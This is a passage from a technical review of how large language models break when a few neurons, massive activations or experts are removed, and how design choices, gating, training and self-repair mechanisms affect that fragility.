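| Perplexity, intact | 8.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
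| Perplexity, top five zeroed | 123 | 7,707 | 1,135 |
| Perplexity, only top five kept | 21.0 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Accuracy, intact | 73.0% | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Accuracy, top five zeroed | 39.4% | 38.9% | 38.1% |
| Accuracy, only top five kept | 71.0% | 59.4% | 76.4% |

Zeroing five neurons adds 2.7 nats of loss in the 8B model, 7.3 in the 70B and 5.8 in the 405B. All three exceed the tenfold threshold, the two larger models by much more. This difference doesn't show up in accuracy, because all three models fall to about 40% on these five tests, which is what guessing gives.

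Part of the gap could arise because larger models start with a lower loss. On Wikipedia text, the intact 405B model has a perplexity of 1.41, presumably because it has memorised much of Wikipedia, and its loss is 1.4 nats lower than the 8B model's. But the ablation adds 4.2 nats more to the 405B model's loss than to the 8B model's, so the lower starting point can't account for most of the difference. On web text, where memorisation should matter less, the added losses are 2.6, 6.9 and 5.1 nats, in the same order.

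A more serious doubt is that the damage to the 8B model looks too small, since Li's clamp on three coordinates added about 11 nats in the same model. Five neurons may supply only part of the massive activation in Llama 3 8B but nearly all of it in the larger two models. If so, the differences in damage partly reflect how much of the activation the five neurons supply, as well as how much each model depends on it. The 405B model also ran in 8-bit form, unlike the others, although its intact scores show no sign of harm. The experiment does establish that removing five neurons in one early layer is enough to break a 405-billion-parameter model, and that the 120 layers after the damage do not repair it.

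The effect differs in other model families. In the Llama models, silencing three neurons noticeably lowers accuracy at every size. Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, performs considerably worse after losing 50 neurons but does not break down completely. In the Phi-3 family, the 3.8B model is sensitive to losing neurons, while the 14B model is not. This is one of the few cases in which the larger model is clearly more robust, although Microsoft also trained the two models for different lengths of time.

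### Why keeping one neuron is enough only in small models

In the reverse test, Oh and colleagues also varied how many neurons they kept. Keeping one neuron preserved nearly all the accuracy of models up to 13B parameters, but models of 70B and above needed about 30.

This is compatible with the zeroing result, because spreading work over more neurons protects a model only if some of them are spare. If none are, losing five neurons can damage a 70B model at least as much as an 8B model, even if the 70B model spreads the work over 30.

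Suppose, with invented figures, that a model works normally with 95% of its massive activation, works slightly worse with 75%, and collapses with 25%. In a small model, one neuron supplies 95%, so the model works normally with that neuron alone and collapses without it. In a large model, the top five neurons supply 75% and the next 25 supply another 20%. If the top five are removed, only 25% is left and the model collapses. If only the top five are kept, the model loses some accuracy, and keeping all 30 restores normal performance. The large model therefore depends on more neurons, but removing a few of them still breaks it.

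The scaling experiment on Llama 3.3 70B fits this pattern, since scaling its critical neurons by 0.5 did little harm but scaling them by 0.3 was catastrophic. Measuring how much of the massive activation remains after each removal would test the explanation directly.

The figure of 30 also depends on the measure. Keeping only five neurons raises perplexity by 0.9 nats in the 8B model, but by 0.2 in the 70B and 0.5 in the 405B. The smaller rise in the larger models is expected, because the test removes most of one feed-forward block, and one block matters less in a model with 80 or 126 blocks than in one with 32.

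The 70B model's accuracy is the unusual result. It fell from 85.8% to 45.9% on ARC-Easy and to chance on the harder ARC-Challenge, but barely changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Nothing similar happened in the 405B model, so the result seems more likely to be specific to the 70B model than an effect of size.

### Counts of critical neurons

Qin and colleagues count how many neurons it takes to raise perplexity tenfold. In instruction-tuned Llama 3 models from three different releases (3.2, 3 and 3.3), the count is 4 at 1B, 4 at 3B, 5 at 8B and 7 at 70B. In Qwen2.5, the counts from the smallest model (0.5B) to the largest (72B) are 3, 11, 5, 10, 4, 45 and 3. The rank correlation between size and count across these seven Qwen models is about 0.04, which indicates almost no relationship.

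They also express each count as a share of all neurons. In Llama 3 this share falls tenfold between the 1B and 70B models, from 6.4 to 0.6 per hundred million, almost entirely because the larger model has more neurons. By their count, it has 18 times as many, while its critical set is only 1.75 times as large. If the critical set had been four neurons in both models, the share would have fallen further. A lower share therefore doesn't by itself mean that a larger model is more fragile, since the share can fall while the number of neurons a model can lose without breaking stays constant or grows.

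The counts are upper limits, because the search never drops a neuron it has added. If two neurons were enough to break a model but ranked first and 45th, the search would report 45. Qin and colleagues tested smaller subsets only in the 1B and 3B Llama models. The true minimum could also be 4 in the 8B and 70B models, in which case there would be no rise from 4 to 7.

Their results for fine-tuned models suggest this is a real possibility. DeepSeek made a reasoning model by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B, and it collapses after losing 3 neurons, while the original collapses after losing 7. A similar DeepSeek model based on an 8B Llama also collapses after losing 3. The count therefore varies more between two versions of one 70B model than between Llama models of 1B and 70B.

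Critical neurons tend to stay in place through fine-tuning, so the three neurons are probably among the seven. Silencing only those three in Llama 3.3 70B would show whether the other four matter.

The Qwen counts are partly repeated in DeepSeek's fine-tuned Qwen models, so they are not pure noise. The fine-tuned models break after 23, 3, 4 and 28 neurons are removed at 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B. In both sets of models, the 14B model breaks after four and the 32B model takes the most. Either the 32B model is harder to break or its critical neurons are harder to rank, but size alone can't be the reason, since the 72B model fails after three.

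The ranking also depends on the search settings. For Llama 3.3 70B, the count fluctuated until the search used strong enough added noise and enough samples, then settled at seven. The same settings may not be adequate for every model.

### Massive activations in Llama and Gemma

Owen and colleagues zeroed all the massive activations at the point where they first appear, so the choice of how many to remove does not arise in the same way. In Llama 3.2, this did more damage to the larger model. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.07 to 6,249 in the 1B model and from 7.26 to 18,441 in the 3B model, which are increases in loss of 6.5 and 7.8 nats.

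In Gemma 3, the damage shows no consistent trend with model size. Zeroing barely raised perplexity in the 1B model (9.79 to 10.21) and the 12B model (5.49 to 5.52), but raised it from 6.88 to 172 in the 4B model. The same pattern appeared without the start token, so it is not an accident of one run. The activations themselves don't easily explain why only the 4B model breaks, since they grow from layer to layer in all three models and also occur at ordinary words such as "cold" in both the 4B and 12B models.

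In Gemma 2, the damage was much smaller in the larger model. Perplexity rose from 8.05 to 102 in the 2B model but only from 6.38 to 7.09 in the 9B model.

The 2B result conflicts with *House of Cards*, in which Oh and colleagues found the whole Gemma 2 family exceptionally resilient. Even zeroing every row of the gate and up matrices in the chosen layer caused no noticeable loss of accuracy in any of the models, including the 2B.

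Owen and colleagues deleted values from the residual stream, regardless of which component had produced them, whereas Oh and colleagues disabled one feed-forward block. In Gemma 2, activations build up over many layers, so other blocks may still supply the massive activations when that one is disabled.

The measures also differ, and a model can keep much of its multiple-choice accuracy after a large rise in perplexity, as OLMo-7B did. The first difference seems the more likely explanation, because removing a whole block without visible effect suggests that the block was not the main source. Measuring perplexity after both ablations in Gemma 2 2B would settle which explanation is right.

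Owen and colleagues also ran the intact models without a start token, and this harmed the larger models more. In Gemma 2, omitting the token added 2.0 nats in the 2B model and 3.0 in the 9B. In Gemma 3, it added 0.18, 0.21 and 0.96 nats at 1B, 4B and 12B. The larger Gemma models therefore work well without their massive activations but do worse than the smaller ones without the token that usually carries them. Omitting a token differs from removing a component, and it gives the model an input format that was rare in training, but the results show that a trend with size can reverse when the intervention changes.

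### Stronger sinks in larger models

Attention sinks become more common with size, at least in Llama 3.1. Barbero and colleagues measured the share of heads that give the start token more than 80% of their attention on average, over 170 prompts. The share was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B and 78% in the 405B. They used a threshold of 80% instead of the usual 30%. At 30%, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B already have a sink, which leaves almost no room for an increase in larger models.

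The additional sinks must be in later layers. Massive activations arise in layer 2 of 32, layer 4 of 80 and layer 6 of 126, so the layers before them make up about the same small share of each model and can't explain the increase.

As with critical neurons, the percentage alone can be misleading. The percentage of heads without a strong sink falls from 54% to 22%, but the number of such heads rises from about 550 to 3,500, because the 405B model has nearly sixteen times as many heads in total.

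Barbero and colleagues measured attention rather than damage, and stronger sinks could affect fragility in two opposite ways. If more heads rely on the sink, more of them may go wrong when the massive activations disappear. But a head that nearly always attends to the sink may add little to the residual stream, so removing it should do little damage. A larger model could therefore suffer more from losing its massive activations but less from losing a typical head.

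### Whether any trend survives

The table shows how much each ablation raises the loss, in nats per token of Wikipedia text. Each row runs from the smallest model to the largest.

| Removed | Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Number removed | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super weights | OLMo | 1, 7 | 2, 2 | 8.2, 8.4 |
| Top neurons of one layer | Llama 3 and 3.1 | 8, 70, 405 | 5, 5, 5 | 2.9, 8.3, 7.1 |
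| Massive activations | Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | all | 6.5, 7.8 |
| Massive activations | Gemma 2 | 2, 9 | all | 2.5, 0.1 |
| Massive activations | Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 | all | 0.04, 3.2, 0.01 |
| Critical neurons | Llama 3, 3.2 and 3.3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 4, 4, 5, 7 | 11.4, 10.3, 11.8, 13.5 |
| Critical neurons | Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | 3, 11, 5, 10, 4, 45, 3 | 11.5, 3.5, 5.7, 9.2, 5.7, 2.6, 7.7 |
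| Critical neurons | Gemma | 2, 7 | 9, 3 | 35, 48 |

In the first five rows, the rule is the same at every model size. The damage there grew in four of the seven steps from a smaller model to a larger one and shrank in the other three. In the last three rows, the number of neurons varies, so the added losses are not strictly comparable, but they also show no steady decline.

Larger models seem to suffer less from the loss of a few components in Gemma 2 and Phi-3, but not in Llama, where larger models if anything suffer more. No single trend fits all the families. In the neuron experiments on Llama and Qwen, silencing five neurons or fewer is still enough to break at least one model at 0.5, 1, 3, 7, 8, 14, 70, 72 and 405 billion parameters. Among the sizes tested above 2 billion, 32 billion is the only one where no such set has been found.

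Models of similar size often differ more than models of very different size. The same ablation adds 3.2 nats in Gemma 3 4B and almost nothing in Gemma 3 12B, while OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B differ by only 0.2 nats. Size alone can't explain that pattern, so the models' design and training must explain at least part of it.

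## Architecture and training as explanations of fragility

OLMo-7B and OLMo 2 7B are about the same size, but Owen and colleagues found massive activations only in the older model. When they set these activations to zero in the July 2024 version of OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 7.14 to about 15,550. For OLMo 2, released four months later, the developers moved normalization from the input of each block to its output and made many other changes.

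Cases like this suggest that design and training predict fragility better than parameter count does. The argument has two premises: that design and training determine whether a model forms massive activations, and that a model without massive activations can lose any single component and still work. Several groups have trained matched models to learn which choices produce massive activations, but hardly any have then removed components from those models to see whether the models break.

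Outliers and fragility don't always occur together. Zeroing the massive activations in GPT-2 and OPT-6.7B does almost no harm, and a model without massive activations might still depend on another component, such as an early attention head.

### Norms after each block

In most of the models discussed so far, a block normalises its input but adds its output to the residual stream as it is. Gemma 2 normalises the output too:

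h ← h + RMSNorm(F(RMSNorm(h)))

Oh and colleagues connect these extra norms with Gemma 2's resilience to their ablations. The norm limits how much a block can write. No entry of a vector can exceed the vector's length, and RMSNorm sets that length to √d, so for every coordinate k

|RMSNorm(h)ₖ| ≤ √d

In a stream of 4,096 numbers, a block with a norm on its output can write at most 64 to any one coordinate. The feed-forward block that creates the massive activations in Llama 2 7B writes about 2,600 to one coordinate. With the norm, reaching that value would take about 40 blocks, all writing the maximum to the same coordinate.

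However, the limit applies before the norm's learned scale. At a block's output, the scaled result goes straight into the stream, so a learned scale of 40 would allow the full 2,600 again. Something like this seems to happen in Gemma 3, which also has output norms. Its activations can pass 65,536, roughly the largest number fp16 can store, and Owen and colleagues cite an investigation that traced the problem to the output norms. Zeroing the massive activations breaks Gemma 3 4B but not 12B, although both models arrange their norms the same way. Output norms alone therefore don't guarantee small outliers or a robust model.

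### Variants of one 7B model

Released models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of one choice. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models from scratch, nearly all on 100 billion tokens, and changed one setting or a few related ones at a time. The baseline has 7 billion parameters and 32 heads per layer, each with 128 dimensions.

| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
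|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Added norm after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Norm after each block, input norm only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of the norm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Head dimension 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Head dimension 8, with 512 heads | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| Head dimension 256, with 16 heads | 10.1 | 52.1% | 3,429 |
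| Maximum context of 256 tokens | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss only on positions 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Either massive activations or attention sinks can nearly disappear without the model getting worse at prediction. With output norms and normalised queries and keys, the largest activation fell to 92, below the threshold for a massive activation, but 42% of heads still had a sink. When the loss excluded the first 1,024 positions, most sinks disappeared but the largest activation grew tenfold, so a remedy for sinks could make massive activations larger.

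Smaller heads reduced both phenomena but raised perplexity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues think that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key well apart from the others. Part of the rise in perplexity must come from reduced attention capacity, because the rise was smaller when the model had 512 heads to make up for the lost dimensions. The Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all use heads of 128 dimensions, so head size can't cause a trend with model size among them.

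The design of the feed-forward block matters less than the amplifier mechanism might suggest. Values still reached 688 in a model with plain linear feed-forward layers and 637 in one with only attention layers. In both models, they built up over several layers instead of jumping in one. If fragility comes from relying on a single block, these two models should be harder to break than the baseline, even though they have sinks in more of their heads. Deleting their massive activations would test this.

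The paper measures outliers, sinks and perplexity in these variants but does not test what happens when a component is removed. Arithmetic suggests that some of the variants could still be fragile. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one coordinate of the stream holds the largest activation and the other 4,095 hold 0.5 each. If the largest activation is 3,818, deleting it makes the others 119 times larger after normalisation. The factor is 16 if it is 520, and 3 if it is 92. On these invented figures, the extra output norm alone reduces the disturbance, but the disturbance is still large.

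DynamicTanh should behave differently. It replaces the norm with a function that treats each coordinate x separately:

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

where α, γ and β are learned. There is no shared divisor, so deleting one coordinate doesn't change what the next block receives from the others. The model would still lose whatever the deleted value itself contributed, such as part of the sink's key. Comparing the two kinds of model after the same deletion would separate those two sources of damage.

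### Other ways for a head to do nothing

If a model forms sinks because its heads have no other way to do nothing, giving them another way might make both the sinks and the massive activations unnecessary. Three designs for doing this are common.

The oldest adds a learned key k′ and a learned value v′ to each head, as if every text contained an extra token. Write sᵢ for the match score between the current query q and the key of token i, and m for the head's dimension. The head's output becomes

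output = ( Σ exp(sᵢ) vᵢ + exp(s′) v′ ) / ( Σ exp(sᵢ) + exp(s′) ), with s′ = q · k′ / √m

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that massive activations act as constants, so they proposed adding biases that give attention an extra key. A GPT-2 retrained with these biases had no massive activations. Owen and colleagues reproduced that result, but their model scored lower than the ordinary one on HellaSwag throughout training. The biases did not remove massive activations from a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, where the largest activation was 1,512 with them and 1,416 without. Attention concentrated on the extra key from layer 3 to layer 6, then returned to the start token. The biases therefore worked in the GPT-2 architecture, whose released model hardly depends on its massive activations, but not in the Llama architecture, whose released models depend on them heavily.

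OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, from 2025, use a simpler version. Each head has one learned number b, a sink logit, which appears only in the denominator:

output = Σ exp(sᵢ) vᵢ / ( exp(b) + Σ exp(sᵢ) )

Each sink logit in gpt-oss is equivalent to an extra token with a fixed score and a value vector of zero. The weights on real tokens can therefore sum to less than one, so a head can output almost nothing without using the first token. OpenAI didn't release a matched model without sink logits, so gpt-oss alone can't show how they affect fragility.

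Gated attention instead reduces the output after the head has computed it. If Y is the output and X is the current token's normalised vector, the gated output is

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

where W is learned and σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared versions of this gate in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. The activations below are the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers.

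| Gate | Activation | Attention to the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| One per number in each head's output | 94 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| One per head | 98 | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 286 | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors instead of the output | 125 | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| On the output, but the same for every input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.92 |

Using one gate per head is almost as effective as using one per number, and it adds only 1.6 million parameters. Gating the value vectors cuts massive activations by nearly 90% but leaves a strong attention sink, so Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks don't require massive activations. They slightly overstate the result when they say that gating the value vectors doesn't reduce attention to the first token, because that attention falls by more than a third.

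Sun, Canziani and colleagues obtained similar results in their 7B model. A gate on each number reduced the largest activation to 202 and the share of heads with a sink to 4.5%, with perplexity at 10.0. Gates that depended only on the token's position, or only on which word it was, left the largest activation above 1,700, so a gate apparently has to respond to the context to replace a sink.

A pilot study from September 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, tested the gate in models of about one million parameters. The average activation roughly halved, from 74.9 to 36.2. Attention to the first token fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%, which could easily be chance, since three training runs of the ungated model gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. The gates were still mostly open after the short training, with an average value of 0.69, against 0.12 in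 Qiu and colleagues' best model. The results are consistent with the larger study's finding that activations can shrink while sinks remain, but they provide little evidence about what a fully trained gate does.

None of these comparisons tested whether gated models still work after losing a component. The models might even come to depend on the gates themselves. Zeroing all the weights of one head's gate would set the gate to σ(0), or 0.5, about four times the average gate value in Qiu and colleagues' model. That head would add much more to the residual stream than usual on every input. It is unknown whether this would harm the model, but a removal test of a gated model should include the gates as well as the massive activations.

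### Weight rescaling and the optimiser

Target variance rescaling keeps the spread of the weights close to a chosen value during training. In Owen and colleagues' Llama-style 1B model, it cut the largest activation from 1,416 to 235 and raised average accuracy from 50.3% to 52.5%. It also cut the median activation from 0.8 to 0.2, so the largest was still more than 1,000 times the median and met the usual definition of a massive activation.

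Because RMSNorm ignores the overall size of a vector, the ratio matters more for fragility than the largest value. By these rounded figures, the ratio fell only from about 1,800 to 1,200. Deleting the activation might therefore do nearly as much damage as before, although the smaller numbers are easier to store in few bits. Combining the rescaling with key and value biases lowered the ratio to about 230, with an accuracy of 52.0%, so it is the more promising combination to test by deletion. Attention still concentrated on a few tokens in all these variants.

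Optimiser settings also change the size of the outliers. In the 7B models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and perplexity from 10.1 to 10.4. Doubling the training to 200 billion tokens reduced the largest activation to 1,848, while sinks became more common. No setting of the standard AdamW optimiser removed massive activations. Using a quarter of the usual learning rate gave the lowest value, 1,447, with a perplexity of 11.8.

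A more radical change alters how the optimiser treats coordinates. Adam scales each weight's update separately, which makes some directions in the residual stream special. In 2024, Kaul and colleagues proposed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before this scaling so that no coordinate has a special role. This is a plausible way to prevent outliers, but the model may still depend on a constant that is spread over many coordinates. A neuron or block that writes the constant could therefore be indispensable even if no single coordinate is indispensable.

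### Dropout and a direct test of removal

The 14B model in the Phi-3 family withstands the loss of neurons that break the 3.8B one. Phi-3 applies dropout to the output of each block, randomly switching off values during training, which should discourage a model from relying on any one of them. Oh and colleagues suggest that dropout and longer training (4.8 trillion tokens, against 3.3 trillion for the smaller model) may together have kept the larger model from depending too heavily on a few weights.

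This explanation is only a conjecture. Both models have the same dropout step, so dropout alone can't explain the difference. Microsoft's technical report also gives no dropout rate. Training the 3.8B model for longer, with and without dropout, would test the conjecture.

Their fine-tuning method, MacDrop, comes with the kind of evidence that the other remedies lack. It randomly zeroes weights in the rows that compute the top five neurons of the layer where massive activations arise. The probability starts at p₀ = 0.8 and falls to zero over the T steps of fine-tuning:

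p = p₀ · (1 − t/T)

Training leaves the original weights frozen and changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can learn to compensate while the originals are missing. After training, Oh and colleagues zeroed the rows for the top three neurons and measured average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 40%.

| Model and type of adapter | Accuracy after zeroing, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after zeroing, with MacDrop |
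|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, LoRA | 40.4% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, DoRA | 40.3% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B, LoRA | 55.9% | 67.2% |
| Mistral 7B, DoRA | 56.4% | 73.3% |

Llama 3 8B with DoRA scored 76.4% before the zeroing, so MacDrop preserved nearly all of its accuracy. The training took only 579 steps. This result is strong evidence that training can reduce a model's dependence on particular weights without changing its size.

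The large gap between the two adapters may come from how the test removed the neurons, though. LoRA adds a learned correction to each row of a weight matrix. DoRA does the same and then, in its common implementation, rescales the row to a separately learned length. If the test zeroed the original weights but left the adapter in place, DoRA would stretch the small correction to the length of a full row. The same neurons could then keep working with new weights, and the model would not have learned to do without them. Zeroing the rows after merging the adapter into them would rule this out.

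The test also covers only the neurons that MacDrop trained against, and it measures accuracy instead of perplexity. Silencing the down-matrix outputs that Qin and colleagues identified would show whether the protection extends to other critical parts.

### Super experts

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that a few individual experts are not expendable, even though mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of the experts in each layer. They call an expert a super expert if it is in a layer where massive activations form, its largest output is in the top 0.5% of all experts, and that output is more than a tenth of the largest in the model.

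| Model | Super experts removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 | 59.86 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 | 10.75 | 0.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 | 6.23 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 | 5.18 | 0.4 |

Removing random experts had almost no effect in any of the four models. In Qwen3, removing the three super experts eliminated the massive activations. Oh and colleagues had independently found that Mixtral sends the start token almost entirely to one expert in its second layer. Oh and colleagues call it expert 4, while Su, Li and colleagues call it expert 3, probably because one team counts from one and the other from zero.

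None of these removals meets the tenfold criterion for a catastrophic ablation. Yet the average score of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, fell from 75.6% to 1.8% on five difficult tests, and the model solved none of the problems from two years of the AIME mathematics competition. A perplexity test gives the model the correct earlier words at every step, so one mistake doesn't lead to another. In a long chain of reasoning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may be why a loss increase of 0.4 nats per token was enough to make it useless for reasoning.

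The sparse design may still limit the damage to ordinary text prediction. Zeroing massive activations in dense models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B adds many times more loss than removing super experts from these sparse models, even though an expert is much larger than a few activations (about 176 million weights in Mixtral). But the interventions differ, and the dense and sparse models aren't matched pairs. A proper comparison would require training a dense and a sparse model on the same data and zeroing the massive activations in both.

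### Hybrid models

Full attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it at each token. Hybrid models alternate the two kinds of layer. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, examined how this affects massive activations.

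In hybrids with few full-attention layers, large activations rise just before each of those layers and mostly disappear after it. In the most closely traced example, layer 11 writes a large value to a token, and layer 12, a full-attention layer, uses that token as an attention sink and then cancels the value. When full-attention layers are more frequent, the activations persist between them, and the pattern approaches the long plateau of an ordinary transformer.

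Su, Sun and colleagues trained 340-million-parameter models with a single full-attention layer at an early, middle or late position to test whether that layer determines where massive activations arise. The activations moved with the layer. The same pattern appears in 12 released models of 1.2 to 397 billion parameters. For this feature at least, architecture is a better predictor than size. Across sizes of Qwen3.5, the activations' position follows that of the full-attention layers, while their magnitude has no steady trend.

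Adding output gates to the full-attention layers made the activations much smaller but didn't remove the pattern. A weak peak remained and became clearer as training went on. Qwen3.5 has such gates and still shows the pattern at every size examined. These results contradict the view that gating eliminates massive activations, although the values may be too small to meet the formal definition in some models.

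Su, Sun and colleagues also tested six hybrids with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters by zeroing the first token's four largest coordinates at the input to every full-attention layer. Average perplexity rose from 11.6 to 20.1, an increase in loss of about 0.5 nats. Accuracy fell from 70.1% to 66.8% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but from 36.9% to 4.3% on the hardest of three tests of finding a fact in a long text. Zeroing four random coordinates did almost no harm in the two models where they tried it.

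So these hybrids need their massive activations mainly to retrieve information, and can still predict ordinary text without them. That makes sense if the linear layers carry much of the local context while full attention handles exact recall. The deletion was more thorough than Owen and colleagues' because it recurred at each full-attention layer.

A further control kept the divisor in RMSNorm at its original value, so that the remaining coordinates did not grow after the deletion. Performance still fell substantially, so the growth of the other coordinates can't be the whole cause of the damage in these models. The large values must also contribute something directly, most likely the sink's distinctive key. However, the six models don't include a matching full-attention model, so the test can't show whether the hybrid design made them less fragile than an ordinary transformer of the same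 size and training.

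## Whether larger models hold more backups

Removing the five attention heads that most clearly copy repeated text eliminates 61% of this ability in GPT-2 small but less than 5% in GPT-2 medium. Results like this suggest that larger models have more backups, yet a 405-billion-parameter Llama breaks when it loses five neurons. Both can be true because a model can have many backups for a task such as copying but none for the components that every task needs.

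### Redundancy, self-repair and dilution

Removing a part can do little damage because other parts can do the same job (redundancy), or because later parts change their output and offset the loss (self-repair). It can also do little damage without any backup, if the model has so many parts that each does a small share of the work (dilution).

Suppose ten heads each add 0.1 to the score of the correct answer. If there is only dilution, removing one head lowers the score by 0.1, and removing five lowers it by 0.5. If the model answers correctly whenever the score is at least 0.3, the heads are redundant, because it can lose any seven of them, but not eight, and still answer correctly. With self-repair, one of the remaining heads starts adding 0.2 when another is missing.

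Comparing the damage from removing a whole group with the summed damage from removing each member alone can show whether the members back each other up. The two are about equal under dilution, while backups make the joint damage larger. To detect self-repair, one removes a part and holds the later parts at the outputs they had in the intact model. If holding them fixed makes the damage worse, those parts had been compensating.

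Counting the heads that seem unimportant can't replace these tests. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup and an irrelevant part can look identical while the model is intact. A large model in which most heads hardly matter may therefore have hundreds of backups or hundreds of idle heads. Excess damage from removing parts together isn't conclusive evidence of backups either, because normalisation alone can cause it, as it does when both large values in the simplified residual stream disappear.

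### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Kevin Wang and colleagues found the first well-known backups in 2022, while tracing how GPT-2 small predicts who receives an object in sentences about Mary and John. Three attention heads, called "name movers", copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers removed these heads, the model still usually preferred the right name because other heads copied it instead.

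Gong and colleagues repeated the measurement and found that the intact model's logit for the right name exceeds that for the wrong one by 2.57 on average. Removing all three name movers lowers this margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads roughly triples, from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight heads at their original outputs lowers the margin by another 0.57, for a total drop of about 0.85 instead of 0.28, so the backups' response offsets about two thirds of the damage. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

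The backups respond to the loss of these particular heads. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the same backups did not appear. The backups also kept about 80% of their increase in importance when the researchers held the normalisation factors fixed, so changes in normalisation explain only a small part of the increase.

The name "backup" may be misleading. Rushing and Nanda (2024) observe in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that the backup heads also move names in ordinary text and sit in later layers than the name movers. When they fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started to move names too. Apparently both groups respond to the same cue, and whichever head acts first removes the need for the others. They call this the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the stream holds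 a provisional answer and each layer corrects what is still missing.

### The Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they measured how much each block directly added to the logit of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced one attention block's output with its output on other prompts and measured all the blocks again.

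In one example, removing the attention block of layer 18 made the attention block of layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention blocks hardly changed. Some later feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a block that directly adds 1 to the logit would thus lower the logit by only about 0.3.

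Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout. DeepMind trained this model without any dropout, so dropout can't be necessary.

The compensation did not extend to the early layers. Removing an early attention block had a large effect on the answer, even though such blocks add almost nothing directly to the answer's logit. They matter because later blocks depend on their output and so can't easily replace it.

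### Self-repair without a backup

Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the removal, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct contribution to it. If a head that contributed 0.5 disappears and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Part of this comes from normalisation, with no other component changing its output. Take a head in the last layer, so that nothing after it can respond except the final normalisation. If S is the normalisation factor before the removal, which is proportional to the length of the residual stream, and S′ is the factor afterwards, then

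Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, because heads that raise the same token's logit write in similar directions. S/S′ then exceeds 1, so normalisation enlarges everything that remains. If the logit is 10, the ratio is 1.02 and the head contributed 0.5, removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the rescaling offsets almost two fifths of the head's contribution. The researchers estimate that normalisation repairs about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

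The choice of ablation method affects this kind of repair. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing a head can therefore make a model look more capable of repair than it is. Deleting a massive activation triggers the same rescaling, but so strongly that it disrupts the later blocks instead of repairing the damage.

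Another part comes from components that normally cancel some of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and a few neurons often account for much of it. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer offset at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined.

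So a model can show substantial self-repair even if no other part takes over the removed component's function. McGrath and colleagues found that attention blocks did much of the compensating after removals in early layers, but that by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from feed-forward blocks that had stopped subtracting.

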